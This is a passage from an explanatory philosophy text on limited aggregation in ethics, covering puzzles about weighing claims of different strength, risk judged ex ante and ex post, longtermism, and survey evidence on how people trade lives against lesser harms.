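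The other reading avoids this problem, but it can make a group lose because someone with a stronger claim joins it. Suppose group A is a hundred people with mild impairments, group B is ten people with severe ones, and A's claims outweigh B's by 100 to 90. If a dying person then joins A, the mild impairments no longer count, because they are irrelevant to the strongest claim on either side. Only the dying person's claim, with a weight of 85, still counts for A, so B wins by 90 to 85.

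Tomlin's cases don't affect the original judgments about paralysis and headaches, where everyone in a group has the same claim. But in almost every real decision, claims within a group differ. Some of the road's commuters would save two minutes and others half an hour, and one may be a surgeon on her way to an emergency.

### Horton's dilemma

A natural response is to ask which other claims a claim can be weighed against, rather than whether it is relevant to the whole decision. A lost finger could then count against a lost limb even if someone else is dying. Horton argued in *Always Aggregate* (2018) that this leads to a dilemma for every form of limited aggregation. Hart restates the dilemma in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) with two hospital wards, only one of which we can help.

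| Harm we could prevent | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of a limb | 0, then 100 | 0, then 5 |
| Loss of a finger | 0 | 1,000 |

Hart assumes that four lost limbs exactly balance a death and two lost fingers exactly balance a lost limb. A lost finger is relevant to a lost limb but not to a death. At first, group A contains only the dying patient and group B only the thousand people who will each lose a finger, so we should help group A. Then a hundred people who will each lose a limb join group A, and five others who will each lose a limb join group B.

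The first horn of the dilemma arises if our rule is to start with the strongest claim and weigh it against the strongest claims on the other side. The five limbs in B outweigh the death in A. That leaves the hundred limbs in A against the thousand fingers in B, and two hundred fingers would have been enough to balance them. So we switch from A to B, even though A has gained twenty times as many new patients as B, all facing the same harm.

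Hart makes the problem worse by supposing that the hundred people joining A will become paraplegic instead of losing a limb. If four fingers balance one case of paraplegia, the thousand fingers still outweigh the hundred cases, and we switch to B after A has gained both more claims and stronger ones. Someone who simply added everything up would avoid this problem. They would help B from the start, because on these weights a thousand fingers outweigh one death.

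The second horn catches views that avoid switching. Hart divides the same patients into two separate choices.

| Choice | One side | Other side | Side to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A: one death | B: five lost limbs | B |
| Second | C: 100 cases of paraplegia | D: 1,000 lost fingers | D |
| Both together | A and C | B and D | A and C |

Groups B and D each win on their own. But if we must help either A and C together or B and D together, we face the choice we just considered, and a view that avoids the first horn must favour A and C.

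### Hart's reply

Hart thinks the first horn would be devastating, but that we can avoid it by changing how we match claims. His principle, Match by Closeness, has us weigh each claim against the relevant claims nearest to it in strength where possible. We then weigh the five people in B who will lose a limb against people in A who will lose a limb, not against the dying patient. No relevant claims remain to outweigh the death, so we keep helping A. Hart defends the principle by asking what we could say to the people we don't help. He thinks it is more respectful to tell someone that we can't save her from paraplegia because we are saving others from paraplegia than because we are saving others from losing a finger.

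He accepts that no limited view can avoid the second horn. We can pair the same four groups differently, as A against D and C against B. The death then takes priority over the fingers, and the hundred cases of paraplegia take priority over the five limbs, so the separate verdicts favour A and C. Whichever side we favour in the combined choice, some pair of separate verdicts favours the other. Steuwer had made the same point with another example.

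Hart finds this tolerable because things often interact when we combine them. If I pick better players than you in every position, your team may still win because your players work well together. Similarly, when all four groups compete at once, the finger claims compete with a death, to which they are irrelevant, and the limb claims compete with paraplegia, to which they are closer than to death. Hart would still reject the first horn, because there the claims added to A are at least as good as those added to B in every respect. In the second horn, D has more people and C has stronger claims, so neither is better in every respect.

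Horton anticipated this kind of reply. Suppose there are buttons for A and B on your left and for C and D on your right, and you may press one on each side. If your arms are too short to press both at once, it seems you face two separate choices and should press B and then D. With slightly longer arms, you could press A and C together, and that would apparently be permissible. But your duty shouldn't depend on the length of your arms. Hart answers that the choices remain separate, even if you press the buttons at the same time, as long as pressing B leaves you free to press C. They become a single choice only if, say, the wiring forces you to combine B with D.

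This is a good answer about arms, but what you should do still depends on the wiring. Hart's view implies that you should save B and D if the buttons are independent, but A and C if the wiring removes the two mixed combinations, which you weren't going to choose. So the second horn brings back the problem of the third option. Someone who thinks that morality is about how we can justify ourselves to each person may accept this, but a consequentialist can't, because each choice saves and loses the same people whatever the wiring.

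### Choices made one after another

*Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) shows how harmful this pattern can be. In Wu's example, you know in advance that you will face three choices involving six islands, each with different people on it. Wu assumes that the loss of twenty arms outweighs the loss of a life, and the loss of twenty fingers outweighs the loss of an arm, but the loss of any number of fingers does not outweigh the loss of a life.

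| Day | One island | Other island | Island to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | Other |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | Other |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | Other |
| Total saved | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | |

If you make the recommended choice each day, you save half as many lives, arms and fingers as you could have. The last section's argument for best outcomes implies that this result is worse. Wu agrees that you should save the larger set of people if you have to choose between the two sets all at once.

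Wu nevertheless defends limited aggregation. He distinguishes an immediate perspective, from which you consider only what today's choice affects, from a planning perspective, from which you compare whole sequences of choices. The argument against limited aggregation assumes that both apply to the same case, but he thinks we have to choose between them for other reasons. Suppose that coffee and tea are incommensurable for you, like the careers in law and music. On Monday you may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday coffee over tea plus a dollar. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but you end up with both drinks and no money, when you could have had both drinks and two dollars.

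Horton objects to both perspectives. From the immediate perspective, you should make three choices that lead to the smaller rescue, although you should pick the larger one if somebody offers it as a single package on Monday. From the planning perspective, you should save the two lives on Monday if you will face all three choices, but save the forty arms if your weak heart will kill you that night. Wu replies that the objection to each perspective relies on the other, so a defender of limited aggregation can choose one perspective and reject the objection to it.

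His reply shows that the two objections together don't amount to a refutation, but each perspective still has a drawback. The comparison with tea and coffee is also imperfect, because you are only permitted to pass up the two dollars, while on the immediate perspective limited aggregation *requires* you to make the choices that save half as many people. A consequentialist would presumably prefer the planning perspective, and would then often have to set aside the rule's verdict on the choice in front of her.

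In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, Kowalczyk (2024) derives a similar conflict from a single decision. Without your medicine, the only person on island A will die, a thousand people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. As before, the arms outweigh the life, the fingers outweigh the arms, and the life outweighs the fingers. Your ship is in fog between two of the three islands, and each pair is equally likely.

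| Position | Closer island | More remote island |
|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | A | B |
| Between B and C | B | C |
| Between C and A | C | A |

In each position, limited aggregation favours the more remote island, even though the people there will have a stressful wait. So it seems you should go to the more remote island even if you don't know where you are. But every islander has a one-third chance of rescue whichever of the two islands you choose, and the closer one involves no wait. Everyone would therefore prefer you to go to the closer island.

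Defenders of limited aggregation have to give up one of two attractive principles, either that we should do what would be best in every possible position or that we should avoid an option that gives everyone worse prospects. The puzzle doesn't assume that anyone is willing to take risks, because the chances of rescue are the same either way. It also doesn't arise for someone who always adds up benefits, because if the million fingers outweigh the one life, the closer island is better in the third position, and no option is best in all three.

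### Other limits and what they give up

In *Aggregation with Constraints*, Rüger (2020) proposes a simpler limit. We should bring about the best outcome unless one person has much more at stake than anyone whose interests conflict with theirs, in which case we should help that person. Adding up benefits and harms may still determine which outcome is best, so this view can keep a transitive ranking of outcomes. But it gives up the claim that the right act is always the one with the best outcome.

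Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, point out that the rule also leads to sudden reversals. It favours one dying person over a million people with mild impairments. But if ten people with severe impairments join the dying person's side and one joins the other, the dying person no longer has much more at stake than everyone on the other side. We then have to choose the best outcome, and the million mild impairments may decide which outcome that is. The one newcomer makes the million claims count again, even though ten people with equally severe impairments joined the dying person's side. This is the first horn of Horton's dilemma.

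Steuwer tries to prevent such reversals by giving people with strong claims a veto. On his view, we start with the strongest claims and balance them against the claims on the other side that are relevant to them. But a person can veto counting any claims that are irrelevant to hers if counting them would stop us from saving her. When Horton's newcomers arrive, the dying patient can therefore still veto counting the thousand fingers against her. Weak claims may still count in her favour, since she has no reason to object to that.

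This deals with both of Tomlin's cases, but adding equal claims to both sides can still change the result. Suppose ten moderate impairments balance a severe one, ten mild impairments balance a moderate one, and mild impairments are irrelevant to severe ones. Group A has one person with a severe impairment and eleven with mild ones, and group B has eleven people with moderate ones. Ten of the moderate impairments balance the severe one and ten of the mild ones balance the last moderate one, which leaves one mild impairment, so A wins. If one person with a severe impairment joins each group, the newcomer in B can veto the mild impairments. Nothing then balances the last moderate impairment, so B wins. Steuwer accepts this because we now owe a justification to somebody in B whom we couldn't respectfully abandon for the sake of a mild impairment. Hart thinks that a version of the first horn still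 applies to Steuwer's view.

Liao and Lim avoid all these reversals by making a claim's relevance independent of the claims it competes with. They set a fixed threshold based on what people need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as relationships, knowledge and play. Adding or removing other options therefore can't change whether a claim is relevant. Death, paralysis and the loss of a finger are above the threshold, so we may add up claims to avoid any of them. Liver spots, hangovers and missing a football match are below it and never count against anything above it, so on this view we should free Jones however large the audience.

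The view preserves transitivity by rejecting the step in the chain from death to headaches that crosses the threshold. A harm just above the threshold outweighs any number of harms just below it. Liao and Lim consider a case where a one-inch cut is barely serious enough to count and a 0.9-inch cut isn't. The view then implies that we should prevent a single one-inch cut instead of a million 0.9-inch cuts. They reply that if the threshold really falls there, the longer cut must threaten some basic bodily function and the shorter one can't, so the two harms are less alike than they look. This reply helps if the threshold marks a real break, but mobility, pain and the risk of infection all come in degrees, and a slightly greater loss of mobility is hard to treat as a different kind of harm.

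The view also has drawbacks in cases further from the threshold. Liao and Lim accept that enough one-inch cuts would outweigh a death, which many people who deny that any number of headaches could do so will find just as hard to believe. They accept that we should save one person's limb instead of giving a million well-off people a million dollars each to spend on luxuries. And on the version they prefer, we may prevent five people's liver spots when we could have prevented ten people's, because claims below the threshold never create a duty. They stress that their view concerns only what we must do and leaves open which outcome is better. A consequentialist who wanted to use the threshold would have to apply it to outcomes, and would surely want to say that sparing ten people liver spots is better than sparing five.

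## Gains and losses when outcomes are uncertain

In most of the cases so far, we knew how each option would affect each person. Suppose a million people have migraines, and a pill would cure each of them but carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. Each person would accept that risk, and is right to think the pill improves their prospects. But if they all take it, on average one of them will die, and the chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%.

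Before the outcome is known, nobody's interests conflict, because everybody wants the pill. We should therefore hand out the pills if we judge the choice ex ante, by each person's prospects. But if we judge it ex post, by how people may fare once the outcome is known, we seem to be weighing a probable death against a million migraines. Many supporters of limited aggregation would then have to withhold the pills.

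A utilitarian gets the same answer whether she adds up people's prospects (ex ante) or the outcomes (ex post). Suppose a cure adds two points of welfare and death subtracts a million. Each of the million people then gains one point in expectation, so the expected total rises by a million. Counting outcomes gives the same total, because the cures add two million points and the one expected death subtracts a million. Other ways of combining welfare can give different answers ex ante and ex post, as prioritarian formulas did in Cathy's case.

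### Fair chances and equal outcomes

Peter Diamond illustrated his objection to Harsanyi's theorem with a coin toss. Suppose we can give one point to Ann or to Cal, and the two outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are equally good. In expected utility theory, a coin toss between them is as good as either outcome. But the toss seems fairer, because it gives both people a chance.

John Broome added another lottery, in which a coin toss decides whether Ann and Cal both get a point or neither does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as better still, because they have the same prospects as in Diamond's toss and are certain to end up equal. It adds that a criterion that ranks all four options this way is hard to construct.

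The formula "half the total minus a quarter of the gap" illustrates the difficulty. We can apply it to people's prospects, or apply it to each outcome and then average the scores.

| Option | Prospects of Ann and Cal | Score by prospects | Score by outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the point | 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cal gets the point | 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Diamond's toss | ½, ½ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
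| Broome's toss | ½, ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rule based only on people's prospects cannot prefer Broome's toss to Diamond's, because the prospects are the same in both. Diamond's toss leads to outcomes that are no better than giving Ann a point for certain, so a rule that averages the values of outcomes cannot prefer the toss.

Averaging the two columns gives the ranking people want, with 0.25 for either certain outcome, 0.375 for Diamond's toss and 0.5 for Broome's. But suppose we raise the prize in Diamond's toss to 1.1 points. Ann and Cal now both have better prospects in Diamond's toss than in Broome's, yet its average is only about 0.41, so we would choose Broome's toss even though it is worse for both of them.

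The mixed rule also has trouble after the coin toss. If Ann wins, we can give her the point or toss again, and tossing again scores higher. We could sensibly reply that Cal has already had his chance, but then the verdict depends on how an outcome came about as well as on people's welfare in it, which a welfarist can't accept. A utilitarian is indifferent between all four original options because each has an expected total of one point.

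### Justifying a risk to each person

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach as part of a theory like Scanlon's. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
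- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children in full health, but it cannot help 1,000 others, whom a genetic test has already identified.

Frick asks what we would choose if we cared about only one of the children. If full health is worth ten points, life with a paralysed leg eight and death zero, Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 expected points and Vaccine 1 gives her eight. The same is true of every other child, so Vaccine 2 is best for each of them. Whatever happens, we can tell each child that we chose what was in their best interest at the time.

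We couldn't say this to the 1,000 identified children if we chose Vaccine 3, so Frick ranks it last. A utilitarian ranks it level with Vaccine 2, because both lead to about 1,000 deaths. Someone who judges by the largest complaint ex post also treats those two alike, but ranks them below Vaccine 1, since at least one child is practically certain to die with either. Frick thinks this view ignores the difference between knowing that someone will die and knowing that a particular person will die. Scanlon originally judged risks ex post but has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

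The argument from one child's interests is attractive but not decisive. Francis (2024) points out in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that a vaccine turns out not to have been in the interests of the children it kills. We might think what is actually good for them matters more than what looked good for them when we knew less. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante approach can't explain why we owe compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices.

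### When we learn who the victim is

Rüger's main objection is that Frick's view makes too much depend on whether we know a victim's name. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 that are stronger. He will either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, in which case flying glass will permanently disfigure the people inside, leaving each at 9.5 points instead of 10.

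If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, everyone who follows Scanlon will agree we should save her, because nobody else stands to lose nearly as much. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage then has 9.62 expected points if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the other boxes. Sacrificing the person in the weak box is now in everyone's interest ex ante, so Frick's view requires it.

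The verdict also depends on how many people are in the strong boxes. With 20 people the options tie, and with fewer we should save the person in the weak box. The sum rule has the same threshold, since each injury subtracts half a point and the death subtracts ten. Rüger thinks this is the kind of aggregation that Scanlon's followers wanted to avoid.

New information can also make us reconsider a plan. Suppose two vaccines would each fail to save a different group of 1,000 children, and we have lost the test results that identify the groups. We pick one vaccine at random. Before we use it, we recover the list of children it won't save, but not the list for the other vaccine. Rüger thinks it would be wrong to switch, because nothing about the vaccines has changed and switching would arbitrarily favour one group over the other.

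But on the ex ante view, 1,000 children now have very strong complaints against the vaccine we picked, while each child has only a small complaint against the other vaccine. So it seems we should switch. If we later recovered the second list, that reason to switch would disappear. An official who wanted to avoid all this could refuse to open the file. Frick allows us to use a vaccine when finding its victims would be very expensive, but this doesn't excuse ignoring a list that costs nothing to read.

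Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to repair the view by asking whether the victim's fate is already fixed rather than whether we know the victim's name. He uses two cases from Otsuka in which we can divert a disaster either to Florida, where Bob Johnson will lose a leg, or to California, where exactly one of forty million people will die. In one case, dust will kill the only Californian with a certain gene. In the other, a roulette wheel will pick the victim by pure chance.

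In the dust case, Steuwer thinks the person with the gene can object to certain death even though nobody knows who that person is, so Bob should lose his leg. In the wheel case, nobody beforehand faces more than a one-in-forty-million chance of death, so we may choose California.

This view protects the hostage in the opaque box and removes the reason to switch vaccines. But it implies that we may hand out the migraine pills if deaths occur by pure chance, but perhaps not if the deaths depend on an undiscovered gene, even though patients and doctors would have the same evidence in both cases. Rüger also doubts that the world contains any pure chance of the kind Steuwer needs.

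### Many people who each face a small risk

Frick's approach has further problems when one person faces a large risk and many others face small ones. A miner is trapped and will die unless we pay for a rescue. We could instead spend the money on safety, which would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred future miners and save two lives on average. Frick thinks we should save the trapped miner, because nobody else has a complaint as strong as his.

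If there were a thousand future miners, the safety measures would save twenty lives on average, and Frick agrees that with enough future miners we should let the trapped miner die. He explains this by adding a separate reason to promote people's well-being. Rüger finds this ad hoc, and notes that it doesn't help with the hostages, where concern for total well-being also favours killing the one. Lazar objects more generally, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, that if total well-being can outweigh individual complaints, then enough headaches can outweigh a death, which opponents of aggregation wanted to deny.

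Judging risks ex post avoids favouring the trapped miner merely because we know who he is. But according to *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), it also makes the risks of most public policy hard to justify, while a fully ex ante view is hard to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis.

Francis argues that ex post views also fail to treat people separately. Suppose Bill has one ticket in a lottery with a hundred million tickets, and he will die if it wins. We can cancel the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. We should surely prevent the broken fingers, since we accept similar risks to pedestrians when we drive someone to hospital.

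Now suppose 99 million people have one ticket each. There is a 99% chance that someone will die, so on an ex post view we should treat the case as if Ted held all 99 million tickets, and cancel the lottery. But Bill's risk is the same as before, and so is everyone else's. The broken fingers stop counting only because we have added up many people's tiny risks, even though opponents of aggregation said we should compare claims one person at a time.

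An ex post theorist can answer that those risks together mean one person will probably die. This is a good reason to care about the expected number of deaths, but it is hard to combine with a rule that judges each claim separately. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

### Taking a small risk many times

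These difficulties lead to an argument against limited aggregation. Dougherty (2013) observes in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that it is permissible to expose a person to a tiny risk of death to cure their headache. If we do this for enough people, we will cure many headaches, but somebody will probably die as a result.

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no form of limited aggregation can survive a problem of this kind. Wu reconstructs the argument with an example that we can adapt as follows:

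1. You may cure one person's headache even if this gives someone else a one-in-a-million risk of death.
2. You may not cure a million headaches if this will certainly kill one random person out of a million others.
3. You now walk down a corridor past a million buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives someone else one of the million tickets in a lottery. At the end, you draw a ticket, and its holder, if it has one, dies.
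4. Pressing any one button is just like the act in step 1, so you may press each of them.
5. If you press them all, the result is the same as in step 2. So you may bring about that result after all.

Horton concludes that we should always aggregate. A utilitarian avoids the contradiction by rejecting step 2 if a million headaches are worse than one death, and step 1 if they aren't.

Wu replies that the three choices between islands create the same conflict without any risk. Horton's argument relies on the assumption that if each act in a series is permissible, the whole series is too, and that if the series is permissible, so is choosing its result directly. Wu gives a counterexample from Warren Quinn about a machine with a thousand settings, ranging from no pain to agony. Each turn of the dial makes a barely noticeable difference and earns you $10,000. It seems you should accept each turn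 considered alone, but you shouldn't accept lasting agony in exchange for ten million dollars.

The example shows that Horton's assumptions cause trouble for people who don't accept limited aggregation, but it doesn't settle what we should do in the corridor. If we judge each button separately, we should presumably press them all, and if we judge the whole plan, we should stop somewhere. A health ministry has to approve or ban a treatment for everyone at once, so it can't easily judge each dose separately. If it judges the whole plan, it might have to ban a treatment that any doctor could rightly give to any one patient.

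### Lazar's proposals

Lazar tries to extend limited aggregation to risk without this result. He uses an example to show what is wrong with the obvious method of scoring each outcome according to limited aggregation and then averaging the scores. In the example, Xavier has a 99% chance of a fatal illness, and there is a 10% chance that a second illness will give a billion people a headache each. We can treat only one of the two illnesses.

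Suppose saving Xavier scores a million and curing each headache scores one, except that curing headaches scores nothing if Xavier is ill. Treating Xavier then has an expected score of 990,000. Treating the others has an expected score of a million, because there is a 0.1% chance that they are ill and he isn't. With enough headaches, treating the others would have the higher expected score no matter how close to certain it was that Xavier was ill.

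Lazar also rejects purely ex ante and purely ex post versions. The ex ante version implies that we should spare Xavier a 50% risk of death rather than spare any number of people a one-in-ten-million risk, even if thousands die as a result. The ex post version implies that we could never adopt a policy that cures minor ailments but will kill someone in the long run.

Lazar's own proposal compares each person's risk with the harms that other people may actually suffer. The comparison depends on how much risk you would have to accept yourself to prevent those harms. You needn't accept a 90% risk of death to prevent headaches, however many there are, so that risk gives you a claim that headaches can't outweigh. But Lazar thinks you would have to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death to prevent nine million headaches, so that risk gives you no such claim against them.

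This allows a government to approve a treatment with small risks even if it will use the treatment many times. When enough people are at risk on both sides, nobody has a protected claim, and we may maximise expected welfare, giving extra weight to the worse off if we wish.

A first version of the proposal would still have us save too few lives. Suppose we can spare Xavier a 50% risk of death or spare ten million people a one-in-a-million risk each. Nobody is required to accept a 50% risk of death to prevent ten expected deaths, so only Xavier has a claim. In Lazar's revised version, the harms to the others defeat his claim when they are serious enough to count against it and greater in total. On this version, we should prevent the ten expected deaths.

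However, the revised version still treats known and unknown victims differently. We must not cure a billion headaches if doing so will kill a person we can identify, but we may if it will kill one unknown person out of the billion. Lazar accepts this because he thinks respect for people depends on what we know about how our acts will affect them. Readers who thought we should save the hostage in the opaque box will probably disagree.

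### Tiny chances for vast numbers of people

Longtermists hold that we have compelling moral reason to improve the prospects of people in the very far future. There may be so many of them that even a tiny improvement in each person's prospects could do more good in expectation than anything we can do for people today. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more on conservative assumptions.

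Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that scepticism about aggregation undermines this case for helping future people, even if their claims are just like ours. In her example, a philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill a hundred million people. The research would save fifty lives in expectation.

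Ex ante, each of the hundred million people gains only a one-in-two-million chance of survival. To test whether so small a gain counts against saving a patient's life, Curran imagines that you see a child choking across a road. It would be wrong to refuse to help because of the tiny risk of being hit by a car. By Voorhoeve's test, a claim to avoid such a risk is therefore irrelevant when someone else faces near-certain death, and no number of such claims can outweigh the patients'.

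According to Curran, an ex post comparison of fifty deaths with ten would support funding the research only if the people faced independent risks. Here, either all of them will die in the catastrophe or none will, and Arthur can be almost certain that his donation will make no difference. So he can't tell the ten patients that he let them die because he expected to save others. Once we discount each of the hundred million possible deaths by the small chance of preventing it, the claims are again too weak to count.

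We could avoid this by deciding which harms are serious enough to count before we discount them for being unlikely. Death would then always count against death. But Curran points out that the same procedure would forbid a convenient new flight path over an island with one inhabitant, because a plane might fall on him and delays would never count against a death, however unlikely.

Curran's argument doesn't apply to every way of helping future people, since some, such as leaving money in trust, might succeed with high probability. It also applies to some precautions for people alive now, including measures against natural disasters. She therefore doesn't take it as a simple refutation of longtermism. She thinks a plausible theory should allow us to prepare for catastrophes and forbid letting a man die to spare others small delays, but she suspects no theory can consistently do both.

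Francis is more optimistic. Suppose eight million New Yorkers face a lottery that will kill exactly 800 of them, and we can save either those 800 or one identified Californian. Francis thinks we should clearly save the 800. If that's right and we judge claims one person at a time, each New Yorker's one-in-10,000 risk of death must be serious enough to count against the Californian's certain death.

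Suppose instead that there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million will die, and the alternative is to save a hundred Texans. Each New Yorker has the same risk as before, so Francis concludes that their claims still count and that we should save the New Yorkers. This answers Curran if we accept the verdict about the lottery. Someone who thinks correlation matters would have to explain why an individual New Yorker's claim gets weaker when the others would die with her.

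### What a full aggregator would do

Someone who always adds up people's interests, and values a gamble by its expected total, would hand out the migraine pills, improve the mine and fund Arthur's research. She would also protect the New Yorkers, saving 800 lives on average instead of 100. To her, it makes no difference whether we know the victims' names or whether their risks are correlated.

Not all full aggregators would agree. Suppose a prioritarian applies her formula to people's expected welfare and counts death as zero. If the formula takes the square root of expected welfare, protecting the New Yorkers counts for about four times as much as saving the Texans. But if she gives the worse off much more priority, with γ between 7/8 and 1, she should save the Texans, since their prospects are far worse. If she applies the formula to outcomes instead, she should save the New Yorkers whatever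 γ is, as long as everyone who survived would have an equally good life.

The utilitarian's consistency also commits her to choices that are hard to accept. She would let the villain shoot the hostage in the weak box even if she could see that it was Zeta, because the 25 injuries would be a loss of 12.5 points and the death a loss of ten. She would also give up saving 999 people for certain for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion, since the gamble saves a thousand lives on average. She could refuse such gambles and still add up welfare within each outcome, but she would have to stop ranking prospects by their expected total.

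## How survey respondents and public bodies make these trade-offs

The argument for limiting aggregation rests largely on judgments about specific examples, such as that no number of headaches outweighs a death but enough cases of paralysis do. Philosophers often call these judgments common sense. Researchers have checked whether other people share them, and public bodies that pay for health care have had to decide whether to act on them.

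### Lives against minor ailments

*Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* (Voorhoeve 2020) reviews the surveys that come closest to asking about these trade-offs. In 1996, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 American students how many people we would have to cure of a lesser condition to match the benefit of saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. When the condition was a small cyst on the hand, 40.5% answered "infinity" or "no number". When it was a benign brain tumour that causes severe headaches, 4.8% did. So about 36% seem to have thought that curing enough tumours could match the benefit of saving ten lives, but that curing cysts never could. However, the question was about the size of the benefit, so someone could think that enough cured cysts do more good than ten saved lives and still think we ought to save the lives.

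Laura Damschroder and colleagues surveyed 827 people chosen to represent the US population. In a population of a million, 40% would cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than cure any number of others of paralysis in one foot. Only 7% said the same when the lesser condition was paraplegia. The researchers then asked those who gave this answer whether any number of people in the world would change their minds, and 59% said no. If that share was the same for both conditions, about a fifth of the sample accepted limited aggregation. The true figure may be higher, because a paralysed foot is not a minor harm.

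Rüger asked 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, whether there was any number of headaches, or of cases of paraplegia, that they should prevent instead of saving a young person's life. About 64% said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, and 31% said no to both. But people chose whether to take part, so those with strong views about aggregation were probably overrepresented.

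A survey of 642 British and Norwegian students was about income, not health. About a third rejected leximin but would still take £1 from every rich person, however many there were, to give one poor person a large enough gain. This is weaker evidence, since losing £1 may not make a rich person's life any worse.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, tried to avoid the flaws in the earlier surveys. They asked about a fatal immune disorder, paraplegia, and a nail disease that causes slight discomfort. Their sample of 389 people in the UK left out anyone who didn't rank the conditions in that order, from most to least severe. Participants advised a health service that could pay for only one of two programmes. They first chose between curing 100 people of the fatal disorder and curing 100 people of a lesser condition. Those who chose to cure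 the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be an equally good choice, or that no number would be enough.

| Pattern of answers | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Enough cases of either lesser condition outweigh the deaths (full aggregation) | 12% |
| Enough cases of paraplegia do, but no number of nail cases (limited aggregation) | 33% |
| No number of either does (leximin) | 12% |
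| None of these | 44% |

Limited aggregation was therefore the most popular of the three views, but most participants didn't hold it. The last group surprised the researchers because most of its members gave equal priority to two programmes that would each cure 100 people, even though one condition was clearly worse. This answer is inconsistent with the sum rule, prioritarian formulas, leximin and limited aggregation.

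Luptakova and Voorhoeve point out that Taurek could accept this answer, since he thought a bystander may do for people what they may do for themselves. But some people may give it because they dislike having to choose. When Damschroder and colleagues asked people which of two equal-sized groups would benefit more, 43% treated the groups alike. Only 12% did so when reminded that the other group would go untreated, so the view probably isn't a settled one.

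### Whether people can grasp large numbers

Luptakova and Voorhoeve give two reasons to care about survey results, although even a unanimous survey wouldn't prove a principle correct. First, philosophers test principles against considered judgments, so defenders of a principle that conflicts with judgments most people share have more to explain. Second, a public body that spends taxpayers' money needs taxpayers to see its decisions as reasonable.

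Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether utilitarianism or our intuitions are at fault when the two conflict. One reason to blame our intuitions is that we are bad at imagining large numbers. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggest that we may not feel much difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. They think this is a mistake, because the 88th life matters as much as the first. If each extra headache feels less important than the one before, a billion headaches may feel only slightly worse than a million.

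One objection to this explanation is that our untrained sense of number seems to be roughly logarithmic. Logarithms have no upper limit, so enough headaches should still feel worse than a death. But the number needed could be enormous. Suppose a death feels a thousand times as bad as one headache, and each doubling of the number of headaches adds the felt badness of one headache. Eight billion headaches would then feel only about 34 times as bad as one, and matching the death would take about 10³⁰¹. A person who felt this way might reasonably answer "no number".

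A better objection is that education changes how people think about numbers. Kindergarten children asked to place 3 on a line from 0 to 10 put it near the middle, but fourth graders put it about three-tenths of the way along. Educated adults may not make this mistake at all, and nobody has shown that how we place numbers on a line affects how much we value people.

We could test the explanation by asking the same people to make three choices: between one life and a thousand moderate ailments, between those ailments and a million minor ones, and between the minor ailments and the life. Someone who misjudges large numbers still gives each option a single value, so their choices should be consistent. Someone who follows Voorhoeve's rule of adding only relevant claims may choose in a circle, as in the earlier case of the death, the paraplegia and the fingers. If many people chose in a circle,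 that would be evidence that they aren't just misjudging large numbers.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

Survey respondents may also favour their own interests. Harsanyi and Rawls tried to exclude such bias by imagining people who don't know what position they will have. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, set up something similar in a laboratory. Groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland discussed four principles for distributing income:

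- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the lowest income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible while keeping everyone above a set minimum.
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In most of the experiments, each group had to agree unanimously on a principle. The researchers then randomly assigned each member an income from a distribution that fitted the principle, and paid them a corresponding amount in cash. Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, only one chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, and ten chose the highest average. About three-quarters chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Many participants wanted to protect people from destitution without discouraging work. One said that "everyone should have a certain subsistence".

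Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that the results support neither Rawls nor Harsanyi. The results count against Rawls's prediction, although his imagined parties were choosing for their whole lives and these students were playing for small sums. But Harsanyi's prediction was about average utility, not average income. For example, incomes of £10,000, £20,000 and £60,000 have a higher average than incomes of £18,000, £24,000 and £36,000, but they give a lower average utility if utility is the logarithm of income. So a group that gives up some average income for a higher minimum may be doing what Harsanyi recommended.

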